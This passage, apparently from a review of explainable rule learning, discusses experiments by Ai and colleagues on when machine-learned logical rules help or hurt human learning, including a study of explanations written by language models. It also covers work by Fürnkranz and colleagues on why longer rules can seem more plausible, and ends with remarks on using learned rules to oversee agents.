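MIPlain splits its rules into small pieces, using four templates with at most two conditions each. The short rule uses two pieces and four predicates, which gives 65,536 possible programs. The long rule, including the short one it relies on, uses seven pieces and nine predicates, which gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation does harm once the number of possible programs exceeds what a given group of people can handle.

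The second limit is how much work it takes to apply a rule. Ai and colleagues count one unit for each predicate, variable and mark that a person must keep in mind. A board counts as ten units, one for the predicate and nine for the squares. They propose that an explanation cannot help unless applying it takes less work than solving the problem with minimal knowledge.

MIGO, an earlier program, illustrates that minimum. It has no concept of a pair, so its rule for winning in two moves is in effect "make a move after which O cannot win at once and every reply leaves you a winning move". This rule is short but takes more work to apply. After X takes the centre, four squares are empty, so the player has to imagine four replies. Imagining them counts as 84 units of work, before the player has looked for a win after any of them, while checking the two conditions about pairs counts as 26. For a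 win in one move, the two programs require the same work, so an explanation should not help.

The results fit this account. People who received explanations within both limits did significantly better than people who learned by themselves, and people who received explanations outside the limits did significantly worse. This may be because people remember only part of a long rule and then play by an incomplete strategy.

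The account is better at explaining harm afterwards than at predicting it. Ai and colleagues give no figure for how large a program people can handle, and they take incomplete recall as the sign that a program is too large. The formula also counts the programs a learner would have to search through, although people given an explanation do not have to find the rule themselves. The count of mental work treats checking for pairs as one step, though a player may have to look along eight lines.

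Still, the game shows that adding a predicate can make a rule easier to use. With the concept of a pair, the player doesn't have to imagine every reply. The designers supplied that concept, but an invented predicate could help in the same way if people understood it.

### The order of the lessons

An agent that learns concepts one after another can reuse the earlier ones, as Metagol did with its string-editing tasks. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) asked whether people benefit too. They taught people to merge two sorted rows of fruit into one and to sort a jumbled row by weight. Participants could not see the weights but could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. Merging is a useful step towards sorting. A version of Metagol that has already learned merging needs three rules to define sorting, instead of five.

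The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored close to the average on a reasoning test. Two of the four groups learned merging first, and the other two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group also received explanations of merging, based on Metagol's rules.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on either task. Ai and colleagues suggest that the explanations fall outside the cognitive window because applying the explained rules for merging takes no less work than merging without them.

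The effect of order may have another cause. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned sorting first completed the merging lessons between practising sorting and taking the test, while the others had just practised it. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that recent practice may have affected the scores.

The researchers also compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting programs. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and received explanations, the number who used a method like quicksort, an efficient algorithm that splits a list into smaller parts, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Their answers were better when they used this method. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used a method like merge sort rose from 2 to 9. These changes are interesting because the participants had little or no background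 in programming. But the researchers chose the most distinctive changes from many possible ones, which makes it more likely that some arose by chance.

### Explanations written by language models

In the studies of the game and of sorting, people wrote the templates that turned logical rules into explanations. This takes an expert's time for every new topic. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this instead.

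The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. A person tested the circuit by supplying power at a chosen cable. The lightbulb came on if the fault lay before that cable and stayed off if it lay after. The best test splits the suspect gates as evenly as possible. With eight suspect gates, a split of four and four yields one bit of information, while a split of one and seven yields only 0.54 bits.

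The researchers produced the explanations in four steps:

1. An ILP program called Hopper learned five small programs, the last of which picks the best test.
2. Two language models trained on computer code described these programs in plain English.
3. Another model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation for each of three lessons.
4. Three models scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The researchers then checked the top quarter for errors and chose one for each lesson.

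The judge models preferred these explanations both to those a language model wrote without the descriptions from step two and to the handwritten templates from the earlier studies of the game and of sorting.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits and for two related problems, finding a clog in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference to the scores on any of the three problems.

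The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, people given expert explanations did significantly better on circuits than those given no explanations or the language models' explanations. Even in this group, the language models' explanations gave no advantage over learning alone. Dividing people further by reading time gave some similar results for pipes and lists. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and dividing a sample in several ways makes chance findings more likely. The evidence that expert explanations help is therefore weak, and the main result is that the language models' explanations did not help.

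Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations from language models do not yet suffice for ultra-strong learning, and that high scores from other models do not predict what people will learn. They attribute the failure to the complexity of the explanations. The expert's explanation for the last lesson is 38 words long and amounts to choosing the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's runs to more than 300 words and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". The scoring criteria rewarded depth and detail but did not penalise the extra work for the reader. The scores also did not reliably reflect mistakes, and one explanation that failed for branching circuits still got 8, 6 and 9.

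Errors may be a problem as well as length. The language model's explanation for the second lesson appears to contain one that the researchers missed. The name they gave one of the learned predicates, "exclusively powers", may have caused it. In the experts' explanation, people must find the gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point. The language model's explanation instead describes gates that receive all their power from the test point, which are on the other side of it.

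This matters when a gate beyond the test point also has a second source of power. Under the model's explanation, that gate might be faulty even if the lightbulb comes on. But the study's instructions imply that the gate works, because the fault has to lie before the test point. Some participants may therefore have learned a wrong rule, and the study cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of length.

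The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may write shorter and more accurate explanations. They might also name invented predicates, since the models in the study already had to find intuitive names for what they explained. A person would then have to check each name against the predicate's definition, as McDermott recommended.

### Why a longer rule can seem more plausible

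Most of these results favour short explanations, but people do not always find shorter rules more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish comprehensibility, how accurately people can apply a rule, from plausibility, how likely they are to accept it. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but implausible.

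In one study, people compared pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered the same or a similar number of cases. In one pair, the long rule classed a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and a brown spore print, while the short rule used only smell. People chose the rule they found more plausible and said how strongly they preferred it. The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments from 258 people on 158 pairs.

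The table shows the correlation between extra length and plausibility. A value of 1 would mean that people's preference for the longer rule always grew with the difference in length, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
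| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Participants found longer rules significantly more plausible in two of the four topics, and shorter rules had no significant advantage in any. One possible reason is that people misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, whereas a rule that joins two conditions with "and" applies only to cases that meet both. A second experiment included questions that tested whether participants understood this. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, but the one for mushrooms remained. The new questions also excluded far more people, with the share who failed the entry quiz for mushrooms rising from 13% to 44%, so the change in results may partly reflect who remained in the experiment.

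Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference with a well-known error in judging probabilities. In one study, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The comparison with rules is imperfect, however, because an extra condition in the body of a rule limits the cases to which it applies and can make its conclusion more reliable. Participants in the first experiment did not know how reliable the rules were, so trusting the one with more conditions was not necessarily a mistake.

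People made a clearer mistake in the third experiment, which showed them how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%), but the second figure rests on far less evidence. Across the 32 pairs, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, while the number of films had no significant effect. An agent that reports its rules' success rates could mislead people in the same way if it has used some of the rules only a few times.

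The participants were not experts in these subjects, but experts may also find a rule too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because the rules used too few of a patient's symptoms and test results. A designer might therefore make an agent's rules longer so that people accept them, but the experiments on teaching suggest that longer rules could be harder to use.

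### Understanding a rule and overseeing an agent

In the comprehension experiments, people learned a rule so that they could carry out a task themselves. None of the studies tested whether people could predict what an agent will do, notice when one of its rules is wrong, or decide how to correct it, all of which are necessary for overseeing an agent. The rules for playing the game and merging fruit were also correct, while an agent's rules may contain errors from its sensors or too little experience.

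The programs were also small. The long rule for the game has seven pieces and was probably hard to remember, while the household agent uses 35 rules. The two cases are not directly comparable, because someone overseeing that agent can look up its rules instead of memorising them. But no experiment has tested how well people follow dozens of interacting rules, or how well they keep up when an agent revises its rules. Weighted rules such as NUDGE's pose a further problem, because people must also combine numbers.

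A person may understand the rules learned from a neural agent perfectly and still predict the agent badly. This would often have happened with the rules that ILASP learned from the warehouse agents. Someone could also have predicted most of the Pong agent's moves without knowing that it was following its opponent.

To test directly whether the rules help people oversee an agent, researchers could give one group the agent's rules and another group only recordings of its behaviour. Both groups would predict the agent's actions in new situations, including some where a rule is faulty or does not match what the agent does, and the researchers would compare their scores.
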